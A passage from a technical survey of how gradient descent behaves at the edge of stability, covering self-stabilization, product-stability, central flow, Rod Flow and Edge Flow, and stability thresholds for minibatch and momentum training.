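These experiments test the mechanism more than they forecast training. The equations use derivatives of the loss measured at every step of the constrained trajectory, so nobody could have computed the predictions from the weights at the onset of instability. The experiments also stopped once the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η. Since several eigenvalues usually reach the threshold one after another, the tests cover only the early part of training at the edge of stability.

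### Where cubic terms are not enough

The bound on the fourth derivative often failed for networks trained with logistic loss, and for a ResNet18. In those cases the loss along the top eigenvector was visibly not a parabola, even over the width of the oscillation. Damian and colleagues handled this by measuring the difference directly:

F(x) = L(w† + xu) − L(w†) − x²/η

where w† is the current point on the constrained trajectory. The equation for x becomes

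x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηF′(x)

and the equation for y stays as it was. With this correction, the predictions matched gradient descent in every setting they tried, with both squared loss and cross-entropy.

The correction also accounts for a puzzle from the previous section, the larger gap between the sharpness and 2/η under cross-entropy. The steady oscillation still has size δ, because only that size balances progressive sharpening. But the sharpness now settles at

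2/η − F′(δ)/δ + F″(δ)

When the loss is a parabola plus a quartic term F(x), gradient descent can oscillate between x = δ and x = −δ. If the loss grows more slowly than the parabola, with F(x) = −cx⁴ for some positive c, the curvature at those two points is 8cδ² below the stability threshold. If the loss grows faster, with F(x) = cx⁴, the curvature there is 8cδ² above the threshold. In the reported experiments, the loss usually grew more slowly than a parabola when instability began and gradually came to grow faster than one.

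### Subquadratic growth

In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) propose a different explanation that does not depend on sharpness changing. They argue that gradient descent remains stable because the loss grows more slowly than a parabola away from its minimum, which they call subquadratic growth. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet on part of CIFAR-100, until the loss had nearly stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In all three cases, the loss was convex near the minimum and its curvature fell with distance.

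One of their examples shows the effect in one dimension:

f(x) = (1 + |x|) ln(1 + |x|) − |x|

Suppose a loss f(x) has its minimum at x = 0 and curvature 1/(1 + |x|), which is 1 at the minimum. With step size η = 3, the stability threshold 2/η is about 0.67, so the quadratic model at the minimum predicts that gradient descent will diverge. On the real function, x settles into jumping between about 1.14 and −1.14. At these points ηf′(x) = 2x, so each step lands at the mirror image of its starting point.

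Ma and colleagues prove that this happens from almost every starting point if f is symmetric and its curvature falls steadily toward zero. In many dimensions, they prove only that the weights end up in a bounded region at every step size, though they may move chaotically inside it. This result requires the gradient to grow more slowly than the distance from the minimum and always to point partly toward the minimum.

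This explains why training does not diverge, but it gives little information about where the sharpness settles. In the example, the curvature is 0.47 at the two resting points, well below the threshold, and well above the threshold at the bottom. The loss also stops falling. Ma and colleagues therefore consider a valley whose bottom is a line of minima with varying curvature. The oscillation moves the weights along the valley toward flatter minima, at a rate proportional to x², until the bottom is flat enough for the step size to be stable. This drift resembles the push from the cubic term. But nothing in the model sharpens the valley, so it cannot explain why sharpness rises to the threshold and stays there.

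The two accounts also predict different sizes for the oscillation. In the one-dimensional model, the size depends on the shape of the loss along the oscillating direction, while in the self-stabilization equations it is δ regardless of that shape. The experiments of Damian and colleagues support δ, at least with a single unstable eigenvalue. Their networks also stayed stable after the loss along the top eigenvector had begun to grow faster than a parabola, so subquadratic growth in that direction can't be the general reason networks stay stable.

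### Minimal examples

Some losses are simple enough to analyze without truncating the Taylor expansion. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, multiply four weights together and tie them in pairs. This leaves two weights and the loss

L(a, b) = ¼(1 − a²b²)²

They prove that for small η, gradient descent started from a sizeable region of points with sharpness above the threshold converges to a minimum whose sharpness is between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. At η = 0.01, the final sharpness is within 0.07 of 200.

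With only two factors, as in the toy network with output ab, gradient descent still converges, but the sharpness ends below the threshold, and by a larger margin when it starts higher. In the previous section's catapult example, also a product of two layers, the sharpness likewise ended far below its threshold.

To see why, let e = ab − 1 and let y again be the excess sharpness. In the four-factor example, two steps of gradient descent change e to approximately

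(1 + 2ηy)e − 16e³

The first part is the growth predicted by the quadratic model. The second part limits that growth, so the oscillation quickly settles at the size where the two balance, e² ≈ ηy/8. As the sharpness drifts down toward 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the drift stops when the oscillation does. The two-factor example has no cubic limit. Its oscillation is largest just as the sharpness crosses the threshold, as in the worked cycle earlier, and it keeps lowering the sharpness afterwards.

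These results are local. The boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is fractal, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues do not attempt a global proof. They also found similar behavior in a five-layer network trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. The network's final sharpness was 199.97, and the last part of its path followed a parabola, as in the example.

### Product-stability

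Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, works out which loss functions behave like the four-factor example. Take a loss ℓ of a single output, with a minimum at z*, and define

P = 3(ℓ‴)² − ℓ″ℓ⁗

where the derivatives are evaluated at z*. The minimum is product-stable if P is positive. Gan proves that gradient descent directly on ℓ then settles into jumping between two points when the step size is slightly too large for the minimum.

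The more useful result concerns ℓ(ab), where the output is a product of two weights. The output ab moves almost as if gradient descent were acting directly on ℓ with step size η(a² + b²). It first settles into the two-point oscillation, which slowly reduces a² + b² and with it the sharpness. Once the sharpness drops below the threshold, the oscillation dies out and training converges, with a final sharpness of

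2/η − 3(ℓ″)⁴η/P

up to smaller terms. This holds for small η and for starting points near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold.

The four-factor loss fits this form with ℓ(z) = ¼(z² − 1)². The second, third and fourth derivatives of ℓ at z = 1 are 2, 6 and 6, so P is 96 and the final sharpness is 2/η − η/2, within the range that Zhu, Wang and colleagues proved. The theorem does not cover the two-factor example because P is zero for squared loss.

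Product-stability is also broader than subquadratic growth. The loss in this example is not subquadratic around z = 1, because its fourth derivative is positive, but it is still product-stable because its third derivative is large. Similarly, in Berthier's result, a third derivative along the top eigenvector made the cycles shrink. Binary cross-entropy is product-stable everywhere. If p is the predicted probability, then P = p²(1 − p)²(2 − 6p(1 − p)), which is always positive because p(1 − p) is at most ¼.

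Stability holds only over a limited range of ηλ, where λ is the curvature at the minimum. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies gradient descent directly to z on the same function, ¼(z² − 1)². It reports a two-point oscillation when ηλ is between 2 and about 2.47, then cycles of four and eight points as ηλ increases. From about 2.62, it finds no repeating cycle of up to 64 steps.

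Where it applies, product-stability explains why training doesn't diverge and why the final sharpness is close to 2/η. But in these examples the sharpness only falls. They describe the end of training, not the long middle period when progressive sharpening keeps pushing the sharpness back up, and Gan says the analysis doesn't address sharpening. Gan also measured a version of P for many weights, derived by Mulayoff and Stich, in a tanh network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. This quantity was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around the threshold. The result is encouraging, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover such networks.

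### Edge coupling

Litman takes a more global approach, based on a function of two sets of weights called the edge coupling:

A(w, v) = L(w) + L(v) − ‖w − v‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient with respect to w to zero gives v = w − ηg(w), which is one step of gradient descent. Setting its gradient with respect to v to zero as well gives either a stationary point or a pair of points that gradient descent alternates between forever. Near a minimum, a fourth-order coefficient determines whether such pairs appear just above the critical step size. In one dimension this coefficient is −P/(6ℓ″), so Litman's condition for the pairs to appear is the same as Gan's product-stability.

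The argument about sharpness uses the exact one-step formula from the section on quadratics. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ the weighted average curvature along it. Adding up the loss changes over K steps gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))

If the loss stays bounded while the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, dividing by that sum makes the right-hand side approach zero. The average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, must then approach 2/η. In Litman's runs at four step sizes, it did so within 4,000 steps. Unlike the coupling theorem, this result doesn't require a start near the threshold or only one unstable eigenvalue.

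But the argument holds only if training doesn't diverge. On a quadratic with sharpness above 2/η, the loss grows without bound, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Litman also shows that steps grow geometrically if the curvature along them stays above this threshold by a fixed margin, so a bounded path cannot remain there. This result doesn't explain what keeps the path bounded.

The average of rₖ does not determine the sharpness at the weights. In the one-dimensional example of Ma and colleagues, the loss is the same after every jump, so rₖ is always 2/η = 0.67, but the curvature is only 0.47 at both points where the weights land. Litman proves that the sharpness reaches at least rₖ somewhere along each step, but this sets no upper bound. Something has to push the sharpness down to keep it from rising far above 2/η, and among these accounts only self-stabilization provides that push while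 progressive sharpening is still under way.

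## Predicting the long-run path of gradient descent

Self-stabilization explains how training recovers from an episode of instability, but not where the weights end up after thousands of steps. The quadratic model doesn't predict this either, although it predicts the next few steps well if it is rebuilt often enough. Each rebuilt model starts from the true weights, so the previous model's error doesn't carry over. A prediction of the whole path is never corrected this way, so errors that consistently point in the same direction add up.

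### A small push that accumulates

Omitting the cubic term's push is an error of this kind. In the worked cycle of the previous section, η was 0.01, the steady oscillation had size δ = 0.01, and ‖∇S‖ was about 1,414. Each step jumps 0.02 across the valley, while the cubic term moves the weights only ½ηδ²‖∇S‖, or 0.0007, toward lower sharpness. A model that leaves out the 0.0007 still predicts the next step well. But the jumps cancel in pairs, while the pushes add up to 0.7 after 1,000 steps, 70 times the size of the oscillation.

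Gradient flow never oscillates, so it lacks this push. This hardly matters while the sharpness is below 2/η, where gradient flow is often an excellent approximation to gradient descent, though nobody has fully explained why. Existing bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time, at a rate set by the most negative Hessian eigenvalue, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* calls these bounds overly conservative. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, gradient descent holds it near that value while it keeps rising under gradient flow, and the two paths separate.

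### Averaging out the oscillation

The central flow, introduced in the same paper, is a differential equation for the average path. Suppose that one eigenvalue is at the threshold, and write the current weights as w + xu, where w is now the local time average, u the top eigenvector and x the displacement along it. The expanded gradient from the previous section is

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

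Now average over many steps. The displacement x keeps changing sign and averages to zero, so the middle term drops out. Its square does not average to zero. If σ² is the average of x², the weights drift according to

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where one unit of time is one gradient descent step. This treats the oscillation as much faster than everything else, and it assumes that u barely turns in the meantime.

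The value of σ² is still unknown. By the chain rule, the sharpness along this path changes at the rate

dS/dt = η⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product. The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the push from the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the derivation requires dS/dt = 0. Only one value of σ² satisfies this:

σ² = 2⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩/‖∇S‖²

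When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² is also zero if gradient flow would lower the sharpness, and the path then leaves the edge of stability.

In the notation of Damian and colleagues, σ² is 2α/β, the square of the steady amplitude δ. The average of x² has this same value even when the oscillation is far from steady. In the worked cycle, |x| changed enormously over 96 steps, but the sharpness ended almost exactly where it began. The upward and downward pushes on the sharpness must therefore have balanced over the cycle, and the average of x² over those steps is 0.0001, or δ².

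The central flow cannot explain why training stays stable, because its derivation takes the level of the sharpness from experiments. It predicts the path the weights follow, assuming that training stays stable.

### Gradient flow with a limit on sharpness

Substituting the formula for σ² into the flow gives

dw/dt = −ηP∇L

where P removes the component along ∇S and leaves the rest alone. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When it reaches the boundary, it slides along it. This is a continuous version of the constrained trajectory in the previous section, with one condition fewer. Damian and colleagues also require the loss to have no slope along the top eigenvector, which rules out some models that the central flow can handle.

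The loss along the flow changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η‖P∇L‖²

This is never positive, so the loss along the flow cannot rise, even when the measured training loss fluctuates. Because P never lengthens the gradient, the loss also never falls faster than under gradient flow from the same point, where the rate is −η‖∇L‖².

On the three-weight loss from the previous section, the constraint slows the decrease in loss only slightly. Gradient flow increases both v and z, and the sharpness keeps rising by 1 per step. The central flow stops increasing v when the sharpness reaches 200 but continues to increase z. The loss then falls by 0.01 per step, compared with 0.01005 under gradient flow.

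The step size η sets both how fast gradient descent moves and the region in which its path has to stay. Doubling η doubles the speed but halves the highest permitted sharpness, so two runs with different step sizes can end at quite different weights.

### The loss on the flow and the loss in training

The actual weights sit on the sides of the valley, where the loss is higher than on the flow. A displacement x adds x²/η, as before, so

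average training loss ≈ L(w) + σ²/η

The paper likens L(w) to the loss at an average of recent weights, or to the loss after the learning rate is lowered at the end of a run. The full sum corresponds to the smoothed loss curve that practitioners watch during training, which can rise while L(w) falls if the oscillation is growing.

Gradients differ even more, because the oscillation adds about (2/η)²σ² to the average squared length of the gradient. In the worked example this term is 4, while the squared length on the flow is about 1. Most of the measured gradient points across the valley and cancels from one step to the next.

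### Several unstable eigenvalues

With several eigenvalues at the threshold, the weights oscillate in several directions at once, and a covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ²:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩)

Here ⟨H, Σ⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results, and the derivative acts on H alone. Three conditions determine Σ:

- No eigenvalue at 2/η may rise any further.
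- Σ contains only directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η.
- Σ has no negative eigenvalues, because it is a covariance.

Finding Σ is a semidefinite complementarity problem. *Rod Flow* explains the idea with a ball on a floor. The ball's height and the floor's upward force are never negative, and at least one of them is always zero. In the central flow, the height corresponds to the gap between a curvature and 2/η, and the force to the oscillation. The average training loss is L(w) plus the sum of the variances divided by η.

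The matrix form also helps explain why training becomes rougher when a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, as it did in the network that Berthier trained. At any moment the weights are displaced along a single line, and a steady oscillation along that line produces a Σ of rank one. This can be enough for one unstable eigenvalue, but Berthier shows that holding several in place generally requires a Σ of higher rank. The oscillation then has to keep changing direction or size to produce the required Σ on average.

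### Tests of the central flow

The most detailed test in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* used a Vision Transformer trained with squared loss on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue did so around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow moved far from them. The predicted σ² matched the time-smoothed squared displacement along the top eigenvector. Later in the run, with three Hessian eigenvalues at 200, each eigenvalue of Σ matched the variance in its own direction, although the oscillations looked erratic.

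These results are strong because nothing in the equations was fitted to the oscillation or the loss curve. Agreement on the sharpness is a weaker test, since the flow holds the sharpness at 2/η by construction.

The central flow briefly predicted the path less accurately than gradient flow just after the sharpness crossed the threshold, because it starts reducing the sharpness immediately, while in real training the oscillation has to grow first.

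The same paper tested other image classifiers and sequence models. The flow generally predicted their smoothed loss curves, their outputs and their paths through weight space, but it lost accuracy in several situations:

- **Large step sizes.** The error built up faster as η increased. At very large step sizes, real training sometimes blew up midway, which never happens under the central flow.
- **Kinks.** ReLU and max-pooling often spoiled the approximation. When the researchers changed an activation function gradually from the smooth GELU to ReLU, the accuracy declined along with the smoothness.
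- **Terms beyond the cubic.** On some problems these made the predicted Σ slightly wrong, and the error accumulated.
- **Large spikes.** A violent enough spike could throw the real weights onto a different path.

The last two problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss, and the paper has no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Is the central flow a limit of gradient descent?

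The small-step limit that leads to gradient flow does not help here, because 2/η grows without bound and the sharpness never reaches it. Berthier found a different limit in which the sharpness can still reach 2/η. The loss is g + εh, where g forms a valley with a flat floor and the small term εh tilts the floor. As ε shrinks, the drift along the valley slows, but the curvature of the walls stays comparable to 2/η.

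The motion then has three separate timescales. The weights flip from one wall of the valley to the other at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Collecting the terms of each size gives the central flow as the leading behavior, with the oscillation and the sharpness cycles as a correction proportional to √ε. It also defines σ² exactly as the average of x² over one complete cycle, which the original derivation left vague.

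This formal calculation is not a theorem. It does not bound the terms it omits, and it assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. That assumption can fail if nothing disturbs the weights along the top eigenvector, as the previous section noted. In simulations of a two-weight example with such a disturbance, the weights approached the central flow as ε fell from 0.01 to 0.00001.

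There is a proof that the loss falls along the central flow, but no proof that gradient descent follows that flow. The nearest rigorous result is still the coupling theorem of Damian and colleagues, which covers only part of a cycle.

### Penalizing the squared gradient

An older correction to gradient flow needs no oscillation at all. Barrett and Dherin proposed in 2021 that gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss,

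L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term comes from asking which smooth path passes through the points that gradient descent visits. On a quadratic, the exact growth rate is the ln(1 − ηλ) given earlier, which *Rod Flow* writes as a series:

−ηλ − (ηλ)²/2 − (ηλ)³/3 − …

Gradient flow keeps the first term of the series, and the modified flow keeps the first two. At ηλ = 0.5, a step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.5. Gradient flow gives 0.61 over the same time, and the modified flow gives a closer 0.54. At ηλ = 2.1, the true factor is −1.1, but gradient flow gives 0.12 and the modified flow gives 0.01. The correction makes the error shrink even faster in a direction where it should be growing. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series converges only when ηλ is below 1.

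Tests on networks support this. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* found that the penalty made gradient flow slightly more accurate while the sharpness was below 2/η, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. The modified flow is smooth, so its gradient has only a small component along the top eigenvector, and nothing in the equation starts to grow when the sharpness passes 2/η.

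### Keeping the cycles: Rod Flow and Edge Flow

The central flow averages out the rise and fall of the sharpness when instability begins, along with the loss spikes that come with it. Two models from 2026 capture both by modeling the oscillation with a separate equation.

Rod Flow treats two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a rod. Let w be their midpoint and δ half the difference between them (a vector here, not the steady amplitude). Over one step of gradient descent, the midpoint moves by exactly

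−(η/2)[∇L(w + δ) + ∇L(w − δ)]

The formula uses the gradients at the two ends, where the weights really are, so it needs no Taylor expansion. Since δ flips sign at the edge of stability, *Rod Flow* tracks the matrix δδᵀ, which does not flip and also has an exact update. The approximation comes from turning the two updates into differential equations. The paper proves that under these equations, an oscillation on a quadratic grows exactly when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. For the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴ with positive Q, it also proves that the oscillation settles at a squared size of (S − 2/η)/Q, which exactly matches gradient descent's oscillation between two points.

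Rod Flow's network tests were less demanding than the central flow's. They used a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer, each with 1,000 training examples. Gradient descent ran alone for at least 20,000 steps, until the oscillation was regular, and the two flows were run only for the last 4,000 steps. Rod Flow and the central flow both stayed far closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network but less accurate on the other two.

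In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) ran Rod Flow from the beginning of training instead of starting it late, and the sharpness drifted far above the threshold, as it does under gradient flow. The equation for δδᵀ depends on the total gradient at the ends of the rod. Before the onset, the ordinary downhill slope dominates that gradient, so δ stays roughly constant when it should start growing exponentially.

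Marion's own model, Edge Flow, tracks a center w, a direction u of length one, and an amplitude x. The center follows the average of the gradients at w + xu and w − xu, as in Rod Flow. The direction turns toward the top eigenvector by a continuous version of power iteration. The amplitude obeys

dx/dt = η(S − 2/η)x

so it grows above the threshold and shrinks below it. Unlike the central flow, Edge Flow does not impose the level of the sharpness, which returns to 2/η through self-stabilization.

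| Model | What it tracks | Sharpness after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Average weights, with the variance that holds the sharpness in place | Fixed at 2/η |
| Rod Flow, first version | Midpoint and δδᵀ | Drifts upward unless started late |
| Edge Flow | Center, direction and amplitude | Overshoots, then oscillates around 2/η |

Marion tested Edge Flow from initialization on a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, each with squared loss and with cross-entropy, using 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes. Edge Flow followed gradient descent in all six cases and reproduced the overshoot at the onset. The comparison with the central flow covered only the convolutional network with squared loss. In that case, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent, so keeping the cycles made little difference to the long-run path.

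On a smaller network, Marion split each step of the simulation into eight substeps. The loss spike at the onset disappeared, but the sharpness still returned to the threshold. At η = 0.4, gradient descent and the simulation without substeps both diverged within a few steps, while a simulation with four substeps trained stably. Marion concludes that the spikes are a by-product of large steps and not an essential part of self-stabilization. The finding is also evidence that the equations don't closely reproduce gradient descent, since the timing of the oscillations matched best without substeps, which is the least accurate way to solve the equations.

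All of these models take more computation to run than gradient descent itself. Without substeps, Edge Flow needs two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per step, which is about three times the computation of gradient descent. With the eight substeps used in the main tests, it needs about 24 times as much. *Rod Flow* reports an overhead of four to six times for its own model. In its timing test, a step of Rod Flow took about 17 milliseconds regardless of how many eigenvalues were at the threshold, while a step of the central flow took 142 milliseconds with one eigenvalue at the threshold and 296 with four. Researchers have therefore run the central flow only on small networks and small datasets.

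### Repairing Rod Flow

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected the fault that Marion had found. Their new version replaces the equation for δδᵀ with

dδ/dt = (η/2)[∇L(w + δ) − ∇L(w − δ)] − 2δ

The ordinary slope is nearly the same at both ends of the rod, so it cancels in the difference and leaves only the oscillation. When δ is small and lies along the top eigenvector, the right-hand side reduces to η(S − 2/η)δ, which is the growth law of Edge Flow. Regis and Chewi obtain both equations from Litman's edge coupling by moving downhill in w and uphill in δ.

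The equations still recover later than real training does, because their δ shrinks almost to zero during the long stable phase and needs many steps to grow back after the threshold. In real training, rounding disturbs the weights by around 10⁻⁸ each time the computer stores them, which speeds up the recovery. Regis and Chewi therefore stop δ from falling below a small floor, as Marion does with x. With this floor, the new Rod Flow follows gradient descent through the onset and gets its timing right.

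They also show how the models fit together in terms of Berthier's timescales. Rod Flow averages over the flips from one step to the next but keeps the cycles, and averaging it over the cycles gives the central flow. From the same starting point, they derive versions of both flows for momentum and for Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer. Minibatch training is harder to treat this way because, with random gradients, there may be no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around.

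## Stability thresholds for minibatch and adaptive training

The threshold 2/η holds for gradient descent that uses every training example at every step and the same step size for every weight. Practical training usually uses minibatches and adaptive step sizes, and these methods have their own stability thresholds on a quadratic. Comparing the sharpness with 2/η can therefore make the quadratic model look wrong when the only mistake is using the wrong threshold.

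### Minibatches in one dimension

Take a single weight x, and suppose that every example has its lowest loss at x = 0 but that the examples differ in curvature. Across the examples, the curvature has mean a and variance v. The average curvature h of a minibatch of B independently drawn examples then has mean a and variance v/B, and a step on that batch gives

x′ = (1 − ηh)x

Squaring both sides and averaging over batches gives

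E[x′²] = ((1 − ηa)² + η²v/B) E[x²]

where E denotes the average. Training is mean-square stable if E[x²] stays bounded. Here E[x²] shrinks exactly when

η < 2a/(a² + v/B)

With the full batch there is no sampling, so the variance term disappears and the limit is 2/a, as before.

Suppose one example in ten has curvature 100 and the rest have zero. Then a = 10 and v = 900.

| Batch size | Variance of the batch curvature | Largest stable η |
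|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Full batch | 0 | 0.2 |

At B = 1, the limit is 2/100 = 0.02, the same as for the sharp examples alone. At η = 0.05, a quarter of the full-batch limit, each step has a 90% chance of leaving x unchanged and a 10% chance of multiplying it by −4. The average of x halves at every step because positive and negative values cancel, but the average of x² grows by a factor of 2.5. Cai and colleagues use the mean square for this reason.

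Mean-square stability is a strict test. At B = 9 and η = 0.12, slightly above the limit, E[x²] grows by 48% per step, yet a typical run shrinks by an average of about 24% per step over many steps. The growth comes from rare batches that contain several sharp examples, so a run above the limit can look stable for a long time.

Real examples don't all have their lowest loss at the same weights, so each step includes random noise, even at x = 0. On a quadratic, this noise doesn't change the limit on η, but x keeps fluctuating instead of settling at zero. Cai and colleagues count such a run as stable because the fluctuations stay bounded.

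Momentum makes sampling noise matter more. Andreyev and colleagues derive the limit for Polyak momentum in one dimension:

1/ηmax = a/(2(1 + β)) + v/(2aB(1 − β))

The first term is the full-batch limit, and the second comes from sampling. Raising β shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. At β = 0.9, the four limits in the table become 0.0022, 0.019, 0.14 and 0.38, so momentum allows a larger step size only in the full-batch case. When sampling noise dominates, momentum acts like raising the step size to η/(1 − β), which is the total weight each gradient receives over all later steps.

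Andreyev and colleagues compared plain minibatch training at η = 0.01 with momentum training at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, both with batches of four images. The sharpness levelled off at about the same value in both runs, although the weights followed different paths.

### The matrix condition

With many weights, the Hessians of different batches have different eigenvectors, so errors along different directions mix. Let Ĥ be the Hessian of a random batch and M = I − ηĤ. If C is the matrix of average products of the errors, one step replaces it with E[MCMᵀ], plus terms from gradient noise. Stacking the columns of C into one long vector turns this map into multiplication by E[M ⊗ M], where M ⊗ M contains every product of two entries of M. Cai and colleagues show that the quadratic is mean-square stable if

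ρ(E[M ⊗ M]) < 1

where ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For the full batch, the eigenvalues are the products (1 − ηλᵢ)(1 − ηλⱼ), and the condition reduces to 0 < ηλ < 2 for every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Minibatches add the covariance of M, which depends on how the Hessian varies between batches. Two networks with the same sharpness can therefore have different limits.

Sampling can only lower the limit, because the mean square of the error is never smaller than the square of its mean. The condition is hard to use. For the 657,000-weight network of the switch experiment, E[M ⊗ M] has more than 400 billion rows. The condition also fails at every step size if the full Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Cai and colleagues therefore remove the effect of negative curvature and estimate the limit by simulation, as the next section describes.

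### Sharpness at small batch sizes

In real minibatch training, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports this for networks trained with squared loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200:

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | – | 131 |

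The sharpness of a convolutional network trained with batches of 50 stopped rising well below the full-batch stability threshold. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that smaller batches lowered the level at which sharpness plateaued in every setting they tried.

They looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η, and proposed batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²

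where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch. To interpret it, apply the one-step formula to the loss on the same batch that supplied the gradient. On a quadratic, a step lowers that loss on average exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η. At 2/η, the average step no longer helps even on its own examples.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with squared loss on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Across a range of batch sizes and step sizes η, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there.

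A plateau at 2/η doesn't prove that curvature is limiting training. Minibatch training fluctuates at any step size, and whenever noise keeps the full loss roughly level, a related ratio is close to 2/η. The ratio is E[g_Bᵀ H g_B]/‖∇L‖², where g_B is the minibatch gradient and H and ∇L are the full-batch Hessian and gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano found this ratio near 2/η for most of training, even while the network was still sharpening.

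Stronger evidence comes from changing the settings partway through training. Increasing the step size should set off a sudden loss spike if training is at a stability limit, but should just make the fluctuations bigger if noise alone causes them. Spikes appeared only when the change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Reducing the batch size also set off spikes, even though it doesn't immediately change the full-batch loss or its sharpness, so full-batch sharpness can't be what limits minibatch training.

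Andreyev and colleagues ran a similar test with momentum, using batches of 16. Increasing β from 0.9 to 0.95 caused a loss spike, even though it slightly raises the full-batch threshold.

### Is batch sharpness the right criterion?

Batch sharpness has weaker theoretical support than experimental support. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that if it exceeds 2/η by more than cη, for some constant c, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially. The one-dimensional example shows that this margin matters. With B = 1, batch sharpness is 100, so it equals 2/η at η = 0.02, which is exactly the limit for mean-square stability. With B = 9, it is 24.4 and equals 2/η at η = 0.082, but training is mean-square stable up to 0.1. At η = 0.09, E[x²] still shrinks by 18% per step, so the theorem can hold here only if c is at least about 25. Making every curvature ten times larger would multiply that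 figure by 100, so c must depend on the problem.

The definition also varies between papers. Andreyev and colleagues compute the curvature along the gradient for each batch and average the results, instead of dividing one average by another. In the one-dimensional example, this version is 10 at every batch size and contains no information about the variance. They describe it as an empirical indicator for training with momentum and have no proof that it determines stability in that setting.

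Cai and colleagues object that batch sharpness does not reduce to the original edge of stability when the batch is the whole dataset, because it becomes the curvature along the gradient, which can be far below the sharpness. They instead define the stochastic edge of stability by the mean-square limit, which does reduce to 2 divided by the sharpness in that case. Their definition is safer on a quadratic, but batch sharpness is much easier to measure.

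### The stochastic sharpness gap

Neither criterion explains where the full-batch sharpness settles. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives a value by adding gradient noise to the self-stabilization equations. Let y again be the sharpness minus 2/η, and let ζ be the noise along the top eigenvector, with variance σ². The displacement x along that eigenvector becomes

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

For the sharpness to hold steady on average, the mean of x² must be δ², the same value as without noise. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the mean square at every step, so the factor 1 + ηy has to be below 1 to compensate:

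δ² = (1 + ηy)²δ² + η²σ²

When the noise is small, this gives a sharpness below the threshold by about

ησ²/(2δ²)

The paper calls this the stochastic sharpness gap. The derivation assumes that x² and y are uncorrelated and that the local shape of the loss is fixed. With η and δ both 0.01, as in the earlier worked cycle, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 lowers the sharpness by about 8. Halving the batch size doubles σ², so it roughly doubles the gap.

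The measured gap in the tanh network shrank with batch size as B^−1.27, against a predicted B^−1. The noise variance shrank as B^−1.21, so much of the deviation came from the noise rather than from the formula that links noise to sharpness. The comparison tests only the gap's relative size across batch sizes, because the paper rescaled its prediction to match the data at a batch size of 50. The predicted absolute size depends heavily on how one measures progressive sharpening.

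Two findings of Andreyev and Beneventano conflict with this account. They plotted the gap against batch size for several architectures and found no consistent power law. They also found that the plateau depends on the history of the run. After a mid-run cut in step size, the sharpness rose again but ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller step size throughout. Part of the disagreement about the power law may come from how the gap is measured. Andreyev and Beneventano subtract the sharpness from 2/η, while *SGD at the Edge of Stability* subtracts it from the full-batch plateau.

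The other conflict is about which kind of noise lowers the sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano added artificial noise to full-batch gradient descent, randomly reweighting the examples, which also varies the Hessian, kept the sharpness well below 2/η. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient alone did not, whether the noise was equal in all directions or matched the variance of minibatch noise for each weight. The formula for the gap, however, predicts that any noise along the top eigenvector should lower the sharpness.

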